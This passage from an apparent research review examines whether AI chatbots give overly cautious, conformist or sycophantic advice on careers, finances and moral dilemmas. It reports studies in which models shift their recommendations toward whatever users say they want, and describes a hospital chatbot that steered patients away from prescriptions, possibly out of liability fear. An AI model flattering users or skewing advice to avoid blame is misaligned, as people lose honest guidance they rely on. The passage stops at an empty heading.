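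A risk-averse model can still choose the riskier option. One of the study's sample questions offers a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 20%. The study's estimates imply that all twelve models favour the riskier portfolio. People generally give up some return for safety too, and the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that models are more cautious than the people they might advise.

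The models differed in how consistently their choices followed their preferences. When one portfolio scores two points higher than another on the formula, Gemma 4 31B picks it about 95% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 52%. Llama has the higher β, but its choices are so close to random that it often takes the riskier portfolio anyway.

Details that should have been irrelevant also affected the choices. When A and B were the same portfolio, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each chose the same letter almost every time. (The researchers showed every pair in both orders to cancel this out of their estimates of β.) Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two. GPT-4o's average score on this test corresponds to a more than fivefold change in those odds.

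None of the models favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk. These effects therefore matter mainly when two options are close in value, which is also when people are most likely to ask for advice.

These judgements were about investments, and the models had no chance to reason before making them. A model might treat a career change quite differently after reasoning about it at length. Further training can also change a model's attitude to risk, and Buchanan and Foster could use it to set one model's attitude almost exactly.

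### Advice on quitting, moving and other large decisions

Cahyono and Subramanian tested five models on 100 questions about decisions people actually face, with 20 each on quitting a job, relocating, ending a relationship, having children and making a large investment. One user had inherited money and wanted to put nearly all of it into a single investment, and another was thinking of fleeing a war. The models, which newer versions have since replaced, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

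In one experiment, the models answered freely and GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own. The rubric draws on non-directive counselling, in which the counsellor helps clients reach their own decisions. GPT-4o gave credit for open questions and neutral ways of looking at the problem, and marked an answer unsafe if it presented one course of action as the only right one. On this measure, o4-mini scored 100%, GPT-4o 99.7% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 90%.

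A high score means that a model avoided giving orders, not that it avoided risk. Claude 3.5 Haiku often lost marks for being directive, for example by telling a user to leave a clearly abusive partner or by arguing against a clearly unsound investment, even though the investment advice was cautious. All five models scored 100% on quitting a job, so the scores can't show which was more willing to encourage it.

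An AI that makes no recommendation can still keep people where they are. If the nurse gets only questions to reflect on, she will probably turn up for her next shift, because staying doesn't require a decision. The same answer wouldn't push a nurse whose contract ends on Friday toward any particular option, because she has to decide what to do next anyway.

Outright refusals may reflect a company's rules more than the risk to the user. Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Whether a model refused to answer two of the dilemmas, both veterinary, depended on which company had made it.

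A model can also ask for more information before giving its verdict, which is sensible if it knows little about the person. In Cahyono and Subramanian's experiment, DeepSeek-Chat asked six or more questions in 61% of its replies, while GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies. The experiment graded only the first reply, so we can't tell whether the models would have made good use of the user's answers.

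The researchers had ranked the scenarios by how likely people would be to act, from most to least. The models tended to ask more questions about scenarios lower in the ranking, with a correlation of 0.75. The researchers interpret this as the models becoming more careful as the cases became less clear. But the scenarios at the bottom may be clear cases for staying put. If so, the models were asking for more justification when the reasons for a change were weaker, which is reasonable if the change is hard to reverse.

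Another of their experiments shows that a model can sound cautious without giving cautious advice. They measured how the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, differed between high-stakes and low-stakes questions, then added that difference to its activity as it answered. The model became more hesitant and used words like "carefully" more often. But when asked whether to go for a walk or stretch, it advised thinking hard before buying a new laptop.

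### When the user already wants something

Cahyono and Subramanian tested the models for sycophancy by having them answer on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes", with "need more information" in the middle. They then pressed the models to answer again. After "I want to do it. Agree with me", most models moved toward yes. After "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", almost all moved toward no, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat did so more than 70% of the time. o4-mini was the most stable.

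These follow-ups openly demand agreement, so the models may partly have been following an instruction. Real users are usually subtler, and developers have since worked on reducing sycophancy, as Anthropic did with its training on relationship advice. The size of these shifts is therefore a poor guide to how current models behave. Their direction matters more, because it confirms that sycophancy can push advice either way.

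Suppose a model answers 2.5 on the five-point scale, slightly in favor of staying, when the nurse doesn't say what she wants, and moves one point toward any wish she expresses. Given the same facts, it answers 3.5, slightly in favor of leaving, if she is keen to leave, and 1.5, a firm warning against it, if she is frightened. If three quarters of the nurses who ask are keen and the rest are frightened, the answers average 3, and an auditor looking at real conversations would conclude that the model was balanced. If the proportions are reversed, the average is 2, and the same model would appear too cautious.

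An audit therefore has to test each set of facts with a keen user, a frightened user and a user who expresses no wish. The average of the answers to the keen and frightened users shows whether the model is cautious, and the gap between them shows how sycophantic it is. The frightened nurse is probably the most worrying case, because the model's caution and its sycophancy both push her toward staying, and she may never find out that it gave a more confident colleague different advice.

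Neutral pressure also had an effect. When the researchers demanded a clear decision or asked "Are you sure?", the models moved toward "no" more often than toward "yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku moved toward "no" about 40% of the time. "No" isn't always the cautious answer, since for the person thinking of fleeing a war, it means staying in a war zone.

### A preference for doing nothing

Reluctance to act is easy to mistake for dislike of risk. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared this bias in models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study, as described in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In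 the dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants.

When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than the participants. That could matter to a nurse who feels guilty about leaving a short-staffed ward.

A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and found that all the models except GPT-4o were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People didn't show this second bias. A further study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases and the participants showed neither.

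In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. If a model advises the driver to do nothing in both versions, the deer keeps suffering in the first and is killed in the second, so the advice can't be based on what is best for the deer.

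The share of dilemmas in which a model chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55% (Gemma 3 12B). In each of three model families, the larger model did this less often. For example, the rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake in 23% of the dilemmas, choosing to act in both versions.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that had split a panel of simulated philosophers. The average rate of double inaction was about 30% on those dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had written. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so a model that tends to say "no" regardless of the question would appear to have an omission bias.

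That second problem can be large. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, nearly always answered "no", whether asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it. Huang traced this to the word "no" and the order of the options, and found no measurable preference for rejecting what was proposed.

Some newer models lean the other way. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5 tended to endorse whatever the question proposed, even after Huang balanced the wording, labels and order. If that carries over to careers, Sonnet 5 might approve of leaving when the nurse asks "Should I leave?" and of staying when she asks "Should I stay?" If she asked only one of these questions, the model would seem bold or timid depending on which one she asked.

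Letting the models answer in their own words largely avoided the problem. Two other models read these answers and almost always agreed on the decision in each one. The decisions also fitted well with the original models' ratings on numerical scales.

Lee and colleagues' design would also work for careers. In one version, the nurse asks whether to hand in her notice. In the other, she has already handed it in, the hospital would be happy to keep her, and she asks whether to withdraw it. A model that advises her to do nothing in both cases doesn't consistently favor staying in nursing or leaving. A model that favors the typical path would advise her not to resign in the first case and to withdraw her notice in the second. Findings from moral dilemmas may not fully carry over to careers, because acting in a dilemma usually means harming someone or breaking a rule, and changing jobs usually involves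 neither.

Lee and colleagues found that double inaction became less common on average when the model reasoned before answering or first stated the relevant principle in a sentence. It became more common when the model gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again. They suggest that the model rationalises its hesitant first answer.

### A lifetime of financial advice

The best evidence that models' advice is not simply too cautious comes from personal finance. For *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 US adults wrote messages asking a chatbot how much to spend and how to invest. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 until death. For each simulated year, the simulation picked a message from a respondent in similar circumstances, replaced its figures with the simulated person's own, and sent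 it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew the person's pay, employment and investment returns at random, which determined their situation the following year.

Over 99% of simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice would own shares at some point, whereas a third of the adults surveyed owned none. The rest kept about 40% of their financial wealth in shares. The advice would raise that proportion by 20 to 30 percentage points, nearly all of it in diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone who followed the advice would have substantial savings by age 30. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

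This advice is riskier than what people do now, and mostly better by the standards of life-cycle theory. That theory is about how people should save and invest to keep their spending fairly steady over a lifetime. Under it, people should generally own diversified shares and keep a smaller proportion of their savings in them as they age.

The researchers also calculated that someone would need a risk aversion coefficient of 5.2, which they call moderate, to choose what GPT-5.2 recommended. Someone with that coefficient would give up about 9% of their spending to avoid an even chance of it rising or falling by 20%. So a model's advice can be risk averse and still involve more risk than most people take.

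In other respects the advice was too cautious. Emergency funds and other ready cash came up in 83% of answers, though only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. Under the advice, young adults would build up cash before buying many shares, while the theory favours a very high proportion of shares early in life. For retired people, more than 85% of the recommended withdrawals followed a popular rule of withdrawing no more than 4% of savings a year. Almost nobody in the theoretical benchmark withdrew so little. Those who followed the advice would retire with over $1 million on average and spend too little of it.

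The advice also adjusted poorly to events. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and so did the spending that GPT-5.2 recommended, even though they had savings for this situation. In the benchmark, spending barely fell. When a change in share prices left someone with more or less in shares than before, GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended undoing the change. Earlier research found that real investors undo about half of such changes.

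Some of these faults came from the questions. Only about a third of respondents gave any dollar amounts when describing their finances, so GPT-5.2 may often have lacked a figure for someone's savings. The researchers therefore wrote a detailed prompt that listed the person's income and accounts, set out assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for professional advice. With this prompt, the advice depended less on rules of thumb. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell from 98%, by the count in the paper's chart, to 9%, and spending dropped less after a job loss. But the implied risk aversion hardly changed, at 4.7, and the model still didn't correct for market movements.

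The study also separates the effect of what people ask from the effect of who they are. Simulated people who relied on messages written by women held 3.5 percentage points less in shares and other risky assets than those who relied on messages written by men, and had about 4% less wealth at age 60. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that didn't mention the writer's sex. In these messages the gap was 1.46 points. Differences in what women and men asked accounted for 0.92 points, about two thirds, and the added label accounted for the other 0.54.

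The effect of the label is small, but it is hard to justify unless knowing a person's sex helps predict their tolerance for risk better than the message alone does. The effect of the questions is harder to judge. Men mentioned shares more often, while women mentioned debt and savings deposits more often. A safer portfolio suits a woman who asks about deposits because she wants safety, but if she asks because nobody ever talked to her about shares, the advice perpetuates a disadvantage. The same may be true of people who know little about finance, whose messages led the model to recommend 2.4 points less in risky assets.

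All these results assume that people do exactly what the model suggests. They also come from single exchanges, with answers of at most 200 words and GPT-5.2's reasoning set to low. In a longer conversation, the model could have asked about the missing savings.

### How cautious is too cautious?

Whether GPT-5.2's financial advice is too cautious depends on the baseline. It recommends more risk than people take, but less risk for the young and less spending for the retired than life-cycle theory does. In moral dilemmas, the models that Cheung and colleagues tested favoured inaction more than people do, but whether they favoured it too much depends on which answers to the dilemmas are right. Cahyono and Subramanian's study of career advice has no human baseline and no measure of which choice would have turned out better, so it doesn't show whether the advice was too cautious.

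One way to measure excess caution in career advice is to vary the stated odds of success and see when the model's recommendation changes. For example, a nurse might ask whether to take a trial year that would halve her pay but let her return to her old job if she failed. An auditor could state her chance of success as 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, and record the lowest chance at which the model recommends the trial.

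The break-even chance depends on her attitude to risk. Suppose she can borrow without interest to get through the lean year. If she cares only about her average income, the break-even chance is 3.7%, as before. If doubling her income would benefit her equally whatever she earned, it is about 6%. If she is as risk averse as GPT-5.2's financial advice implies, it is about 22%.

A model that advised taking the risk only when the chance of success was at least 40% would be too cautious by any of these standards. A threshold of 15% would be too cautious for some nurses and too bold for others. The model could find out which applies to a particular nurse by asking how she would cope if she spent a year on half pay and the plan failed.

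## Where the pull comes from in training

A model's tendency to give typical or timid advice could come from the text it learned to predict, from raters who prefer familiar answers, from post-training that exaggerates what the model already favoured, or from rules meant to limit harm and legal liability. A developer who wants to reduce this tendency needs to know which of these to change. Researchers have mostly studied its origins using stories, metaphors and one-word answers, which are easy to compare, so their results apply to career advice mainly by inference.

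### Is it just what the text contains most of?

The simplest explanation, that models repeat the words they have seen most often, fits poorly with the results of *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). The Census asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. When asked for a vegetable, the models said "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers, although "potato" is the more common word. The models' favourite answer had the highest word frequency of the answers they gave in just 14 of the 96 categories. On average, the favourite made up 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency.

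Word counts are a crude measure of what a model learns from text, though, because a base model learns what tends to follow a particular question, and a word like "potato" also appears in recipes and shopping lists. Parikh also looked at the probabilities that several open base models gave to about six popular answers per category. In these models, the answer that most finished models prefer already came first in 56% to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. So the ranking seems to come largely from the original training text, even though word counts don't predict it.

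### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the odds

A model can favor one career path and still give varied advice. A base model that gave nurses' options probabilities of 50% for a clinic job, 30% for teaching and 20% for administration would suggest all three fairly often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that post-training turns such mild leanings into strong ones because raters prefer familiar text, and they derive the size of the effect.

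Training on ratings typically has two aims. The model should earn a high reward r(y) for each answer y, where the reward stands for the raters' approval, and it should stay close to a reference model, which is an earlier version of itself. Training therefore looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y) / p_ref(y))

where both averages are over the answers the model gives. The second average measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so r(y) − β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

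p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that we still have to rescale the results to add up to one.

Now suppose that the raters reward an answer's true quality, r_true(y), but add a bonus of α log p_ref(y) for being typical. Since exp(α log p_ref(y)/β) is just p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so squaring 50%, 30% and 20% and rescaling gives about 66%, 24% and 10%. When α is three times β, the exponent is 4, and the clinic's share rises from 50% to 87%. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities in the same way, but here the user can't see that a change has been made.

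The bonus can also make the model suggest a familiar answer more often than a better one. Suppose raters can tell that administration would suit a certain nurse best, and give that answer an extra reward equal to β. Without the typicality bonus, the model would suggest administration to her 40% of the time and the clinic 37%. With the bonus, and α equal to β, it would suggest administration 24% of the time and the clinic 56%. The pull matters most when raters can't tell which answer is better. That may well be true of career advice, because raters never find out how the nurse's next ten years went.

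"Typical" in this formula means probable according to the reference model, which may differ from what people usually do. If the reference model's most probable suggestion is to study AI, sharpening makes that suggestion even more frequent. Sharpening therefore explains why advice concentrates on a few suggestions better than it explains a pull toward the most common path.

### Do raters really prefer typical text?

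*Verbalized Sampling* tests this on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two large base models to measure how typical each answer was. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far from zero. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. In four other sets of ratings, a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs, though GPT-4 rather than people supplied the ratings in one of those sets.

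This is good evidence that rewards and typicality are correlated, but it doesn't establish how much sharpening results. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably also easier to predict, so some of the apparent preference for typical answers may be a preference for good writing. We also can't calculate the exponent just by putting 0.57 into the formula. The researchers estimated 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and the exponent also depends on each developer's β.

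The HelpSteer analysis also doesn't separate a preference for familiar wording from a preference for familiar recommendations. Raters who like familiar wording might be quite happy with unusual advice if it came in a conventional, well-organised answer, such as one that tells the nurse to spend a year building violins.

Predicting the ratings better wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfect estimate of what raters like includes their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Replacing people with AI raters raises a different worry, that models might learn to reward the predictable style they have acquired. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through post-training as both writers and judges of short stories. The stories became 7% to 9% easier for an outside model to predict in one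 family and 24% to 25% easier in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, training raised their preference for the more predictable one by less than a percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Even so, AI raters don't seem to compound the problem, at least in stories.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

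Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. If raters' taste were the main cause of narrow answers, most of the variety should survive supervised fine-tuning, because it happens before anyone rates the model's answers.

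Olmo 3 is a well-documented family of models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared these copies on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the percentage of the base model's variety that remained.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
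| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate worked reasoning from only two other models. Instruct learned from a broader mix of examples, so it still had more variety to lose in preference training. Think lost 78% of its variety on questions about values and contested topics, which are probably the closest of the 15 tasks to life advice.

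When the models wrote stories, the wording became more varied but the meanings became more similar. If that also happens with advice, a nurse who asks the same question several times could get differently worded answers with the same recommendation.

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, so some of the variety lost in training consisted of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on one programming test and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Career advice has no answer key, so it would be hard to tell how much of any decline came from removing bad advice.

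Other studies place the loss of variety elsewhere. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. The most likely reason the studies disagree is that they used different examples and measures. Post-training involves many choices, and a developer's choice of examples may matter as much as the choice of method.

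### Were the favourites there from the start?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences that the base model already had. They briefly fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 to write metaphors, using training data that never mentioned time, doubt or the other test topics. The model still strongly favoured certain metaphors, such as comparing time to a river.

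They then tried to change which comparisons the model used most by adding one example per topic to the training data. When the example used the comparison the model already used most, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers. When the example was absurd, such as time as a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. It took five to seven copies of an absurd example for the model to adopt the comparison.

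The base model's answers narrowed without any further training. When the prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", the model's comparisons ranged from rubber bands to worms. After the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the comparisons were to rivers. A plausible explanation is that a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and much of that variety disappears when it takes on the role of a helpful assistant, regardless of what raters prefer.

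These experiments used five metaphor topics and small models, and they don't show that post-training is harmless. Parikh's results suggest how the two accounts fit together. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest open model Parikh tracked through training, the base version ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories, and supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged. But the share of the model's actual answers that matched the common one rose from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer the question at all. The ranking came from the base model, and fine-tuning gave the top answer more of the probability. This looks like sharpening, although this stage involved no ratings.

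But post-training can also promote an answer that the base model hardly ever gave. When Parikh prompted the models with just "Pick a word", 46% of all their answers were "serendipity". The OLMo base model never gave that answer in 199 tries, but gave it 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning.

Developers' choices matter too. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while the other did so in only 7. When Parikh switched off reasoning in 25 models that allow it, 22 gave less conventional answers. But Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing reasoning in Olmo did not make its answers more varied, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

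### From what people do to what people approve of

Post-training may also change which answer a model favours. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, had 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict 10,050 real decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. The base model of each pair predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People in such games bluff and retaliate, and the post-trained models predicted this behaviour poorly. In games played only once, where people act more as game theory recommends, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model.

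The result concerns predictions of strangers' behavior rather than advice, but it counts against the idea that post-training pulls models toward whatever most people do. It fits better with the audits in which models recommended AI degrees and fashionable business strategies. It isn't a fault for an adviser to be normative, since a nurse gains little from an accurate forecast that she will stay on the ward out of habit. But the model may have learned to recommend what sounds commendable to a rater instead of what would suit her.

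### Whether different companies' models agree

Asking a second chatbot may not help a person get different answers, because models from different companies often respond alike. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The paper reported that nearly all of them fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver, and that different models gave strikingly similar answers to the same open-ended question.

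Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found these claims overstated. The original study scored the similarity of two texts on a scale where 1 means identical, and treated anything above 0.8 as convergence. Its baseline was pairs of answers to *unrelated* questions, which score about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, even if they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that used different metaphors, such as a river and a thief, 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study. By this measure, the models do converge, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

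The re-evaluation also confirmed that one metaphor dominates. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, while weavers appeared in a small minority. Neither study included a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might give similar answers.

Parikh's census avoids the problem of scoring similarity because its answers are single words, which either match or don't. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the 105 models' answers. Even among the condiments that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard. For 20 categories, the census also has a human baseline from American students who listed examples around 2004. In those categories, the top answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the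 models' answers and 31% of the students'.

Occupations were one of the two exceptions. When asked to name one, the models answered "doctor" 32% of the time and the students 33%. The models' answers were therefore no more concentrated on one occupation than the students' were, though neither group's answers came close to matching the actual proportions of people in each job. Naming a job is also very different from recommending one. The most direct evidence that models agree in their advice is the audit of top-five lists described earlier, in which nearly all the models, from several companies, recommended studying AI.

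When a second chatbot repeats the first one's suggestion, it adds less evidence than an independent adviser would, because the two chatbots' answers aren't independent of each other. Their agreement might still mean that the answer is right.

### Training for harmlessness and the attitude to risk

None of this explains caution, because the familiar answer isn't always the safe one. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) studied caution by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Asked about its attitude to risk, the original model mostly described itself as neutral. The version with all three kinds of training described itself as risk averse in 98% of its answers. It also put less money into a gamble with even odds and preferred government bonds to shares. Telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change.

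The cause may not be harmlessness training in particular. The researchers also had the models read companies' conference calls and score how much each company would invest. The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after harmlessness training alone and 0.001 after training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Training for helpfulness or honesty alone also lowered the score. The 0.001 average could also mean that the model had stopped making useful forecasts rather than started making cautious ones.

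This was one small model from 2023, with training far simpler than a commercial developer's. The newer models described earlier differ widely in their caution, which suggests that its result is possible but not universal. But neither Buchanan and Foster nor the study of GPT-5.2's financial advice compared a commercial assistant with its own base model, so neither shows how post-training affected the assistant's caution. Shapira and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on 1,001 choices between lotteries. The post-trained version was the better predictor of people's choices about twice as often as the base model was. However, they measured correlation, which would not show whether a model had become uniformly more cautious.

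Rules about harm and liability could also pull advice toward the typical path, through the same formula as raters' taste. A company may fear blame if a user resigns on its model's advice and goes broke, while hardly anyone complains that a chatbot let them stay in a dull job. If its graders therefore subtract β from the score of any answer that encourages a risky step, the odds of that answer relative to an unpenalized one fall by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose a model would otherwise tell nurses to stay 50% of the time, to try a year away 30% and to resign 20%. With the penalty on the last two, those shares become 73%, 16% and 11%. This is an argument from incentives, and the size of the penalty is invented.

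A taste for the familiar and a fear of blame push the advice to the nurse in the same direction, so her answers don't show which is at work. Advice to a drama graduate could, because the familiar choice is also the risky one. Suppose a reference model recommends auditions to such graduates 70% of the time and an office job 30%. A taste for the familiar that squares the odds would raise auditions to 84%, while a fear of blame that puts a penalty of β on the risky choice would lower them to 46%. Asking a model such questions before and after each stage of post-training would show which force is stronger.

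## Whether people follow the advice and become more alike

There is now good evidence that people often act on what chatbots suggest, but much less evidence on whether this makes their choices more alike.

### Do people do what the model suggests?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 adults representative of the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss that topic for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the rest to chat with the model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal topic said they had followed the advice. A separate breakdown by topic gave lower figures throughout,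 including 64.8% for careers and 73.0% for health.

These high figures don't show that GPT-4o changed what three quarters of people did. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, so much of the total may come from easy suggestions or a wish to please the researchers. Some people would have done the same thing anyway, for example if they were already about to update their CV when GPT-4o suggested it. Two or three weeks is also enough time for a small step, such as phoning a college, but not for a career change, such as becoming a violin maker.

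Other models scored how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and compliance did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Even when the advice was high-stakes, over 60% of people said they had followed it. However, most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the study included few decisions as big as leaving a profession.

People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence that people wouldn't ignore unusual suggestions if models made them. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%, and this effect is causal because the information was randomly assigned. Experienced chatbot users and younger people, who are the ones choosing courses and first jobs, reported following the advice more often.

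The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The follow-up may have been too early to show any benefit from career advice. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, the benefit of making a big change was clear at six months but not at two months.

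Results from one conversation may also not hold for regular use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than the model's access to personal information on how competent, useful and close to them people found the chatbot. The paper also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons, so people weigh the arguments to some extent.

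### A lean in advice that reached real decisions

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a systematic lean in a chatbot's advice can change what actually happens, a question that self-reports leave open. The study used records from a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, patients who booked online with certain doctors had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before their appointment. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

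The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies.

The treatment patients received changed in the same direction. Among those offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those patients, using the chatbot made a prescription about 27 points less likely and a test about 16 points more likely. The effects occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

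The researchers attribute the lean to developers' fear of liability, since a company could be sued over a medicine its model recommended but not over an unnecessary test. A similar fear of blame might lead a model to tell the nurse to stay on the ward. But the experiment randomised access to the chatbot, not the rules behind it, so it shows the lean's effects but not its cause.

The effect could be larger for career decisions than for hospital visits, because the nurse can resign without anyone's approval, whereas the patients needed a doctor to agree. But it could also be smaller, because she has months to think and ask other people, and far more to lose than a patient who goes home without antibiotics.

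The effects did not spread to other patients of the same doctors, and the doctors went back to their usual practice when the experiment ended. Among the patients themselves, the fall in prescriptions faded over the following months, but tests remained 1.6 points more common.

The chatbot's caution moved patients away from the typical outcome, since nearly all visits at this hospital ended with a prescription. It also made treatment slightly more varied. The entropy of whether a visit ended with a prescription rose from 0.56 to 0.67 bits, and the entropy for tests rose from 0.78 to 0.82 bits.

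### From one person's choice to a population's

How much a narrow adviser reduces variety depends on how many choices it actually changes. Call that fraction *f*. It is the share of people who use the adviser multiplied by the share of users who choose differently because of it. For prescriptions at the hospital, *f* was about 0.17 × 0.27, or 4.6%. If the people whose choices change would otherwise have chosen like everyone else, then for each path

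new share = (1 − *f*) × old share + *f* × model's share

Take the earlier example of nurses who leave ward work. Without advice, 10% of them leave health care, which the audited model never recommends.

| Share of choices the model changes (*f*) | Effective number of options | Nurses per 1,000 who leave health care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.60 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.55 | 95 |
| 50% | 3.03 | 50 |
| 100% | 2.23 | 0 |

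At 5%, few surveys could detect the change. At 50%, the effective number of options falls by only about a sixth, but half the people on the rarest path have left it. A study that reported only overall variety could miss most of the harm to people like the would-be violin maker.

A nurse who has already accepted a clinic job has little reason to ask a chatbot for advice. If the nurses who do ask are mostly considering something unusual, the advice would replace rare choices more often than common ones, and the harm would be even greater.

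### When an AI agent makes the choice

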